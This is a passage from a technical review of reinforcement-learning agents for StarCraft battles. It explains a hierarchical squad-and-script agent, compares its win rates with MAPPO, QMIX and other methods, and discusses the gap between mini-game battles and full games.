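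The agent makes a new decision every 10 game frames, or roughly twice a second:

1. It draws an influence map, a grid that shows which side dominates each area. Each marine adds 16 to its own square, 9 to the squares around it, then 4, then 1. Enemy marines subtract the same amounts. A square next to a friendly marine and two steps from an enemy therefore scores 9 − 4 = 5.
2. It turns the grid into a coloured image, counts how often each shade occurs, and compresses the counts into a 24-bit code. Moving or rotating the whole battle leaves the counts almost unchanged, so the agent can treat such positions as the same. The agent also merges codes that are nearly identical.
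3. The upper policy looks up this code and chooses a clustering strength between 0 and 1.
4. K-means clustering, which also sorted HIMA's training games, groups the marines by position.
5. For each squad, the lower policy looks up how spread out the squad is and picks a script.

If N is the number of marines and C the clustering strength, the number of squads is

squads = ⌈ N·(1 − C) + C ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With eight marines, a strength of 1 gives one squad, a strength of 0 gives eight squads of one, and 0.5 gives five.

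Five of the eleven scripts attack, for example by concentrating fire on the nearest weak enemy or the most threatening one. One retreats, and three gather the squad or lure the enemy. The last two, acting at random and doing nothing, are included to check that the agent learns to avoid them. The squad's reward rises by 1 for each 1% of health the enemy loses and by 5 for each kill, and falls by the same amounts for the team's own losses. It also changes by 10 when the advantage passes from one side to the other.

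The upper policy acts as often as the lower one, unlike in the Nanjing controller. The hierarchy therefore divides the army by space but does not shorten the horizon.

Bai and colleagues tested the agent in three layouts and their mirror images, in which the two sides swap positions. Layouts 1 and 2 have four marines on each side, and in layout 2 the player's marines surround the enemy. Layout 3 has eight scattered marines on each side. The built-in AI controlled the enemy. The table compares the agent's win rates, in per cent, with those of six established methods, including MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams:

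| Method | 1 | 1, mirrored | 2 | 2, mirrored | 3 | 3, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical agent | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.5 |
| MAPPO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| QMIX | 98.8 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 100 | 95.2 | 99.7 |
| COMA | 88.7 | 87.6 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| IQL | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 |
| QTRAN | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| VDN | 98.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100 |

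These battles are too easy to show much difference between the methods. Even IQL, in which each unit learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment, won at least 95% of its games in every battle. MAPPO won every test game without scripts, while the hierarchical agent had the lowest win rate in the mirrored third layout. Bai and colleagues suggest that the 24-bit code becomes too coarse when a battle has many possible positions.

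The case for the agent rests more on efficient training and readable tables. In layout 1, which is mirrored, it reached a 95% win rate after fewer battles than MAPPO, though in layout 3 it needed about 15,000. The tables show, for example, that in layout 1 forming two squads that concentrate on the most threatening enemy works well, and that retreating with the whole army is a bad idea when the two sides are intermingled.

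The ablations say more about dividing control:

| Version | 1 | 1, mirrored | 2 | 2, mirrored | 3 | 3, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.5 |
| No influence map | 99.0 | 83.1 | 100 | 100 | 89.0 | 48.5 |
| No hierarchy | 90.3 | 57.3 | 98.8 | 93.6 | 85.7 | 22.1 |
| Neither | 72.7 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 50.0 | 84.5 | 37.0 |

Removing the hierarchy lowered performance by 70 points in the hardest scenario. But the version without it gives the whole army a single script, so it cannot send two squads to do different things. The test therefore shows that splitting an army helps, but not that two policies are better than one. A fairer comparison would be with a single policy that chooses both the squads and their scripts.

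### From a battle to a full game

Sun and colleagues wrote in 2018 that methods with one agent per unit could handle only mini-games. One reason is that a full-game army keeps changing as units die and new ones arrive. HLSMAC reserves empty places in the team for a few new units, but its armies are otherwise fixed in advance. The policies in these battles don't have to decide which units to build or whether to fight.

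Their rewards could also mislead a full-game agent. Bai and colleagues' squads lose points for every marine that dies, but a player may willingly lose ten marines to destroy an enemy base. A bad choice in a four-against-four battle also has consequences within seconds, whereas in a full game they can appear minutes later through the economy.

A full game also lacks SMAC's rule that each unit must act on its own observations. The player sees what all their units see, and AlphaStar's network used this shared vision to command them together. Methods that do well on SMAC have therefore solved a problem that a full-game agent can avoid. Shared vision might also improve some methods that do badly there.

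A learned battle policy that replaced HIMA's scripts or TStarBot2's hand-written combat modules would have to handle whatever army the macro policy provides and retreat when ordered, even from a fight it could win.
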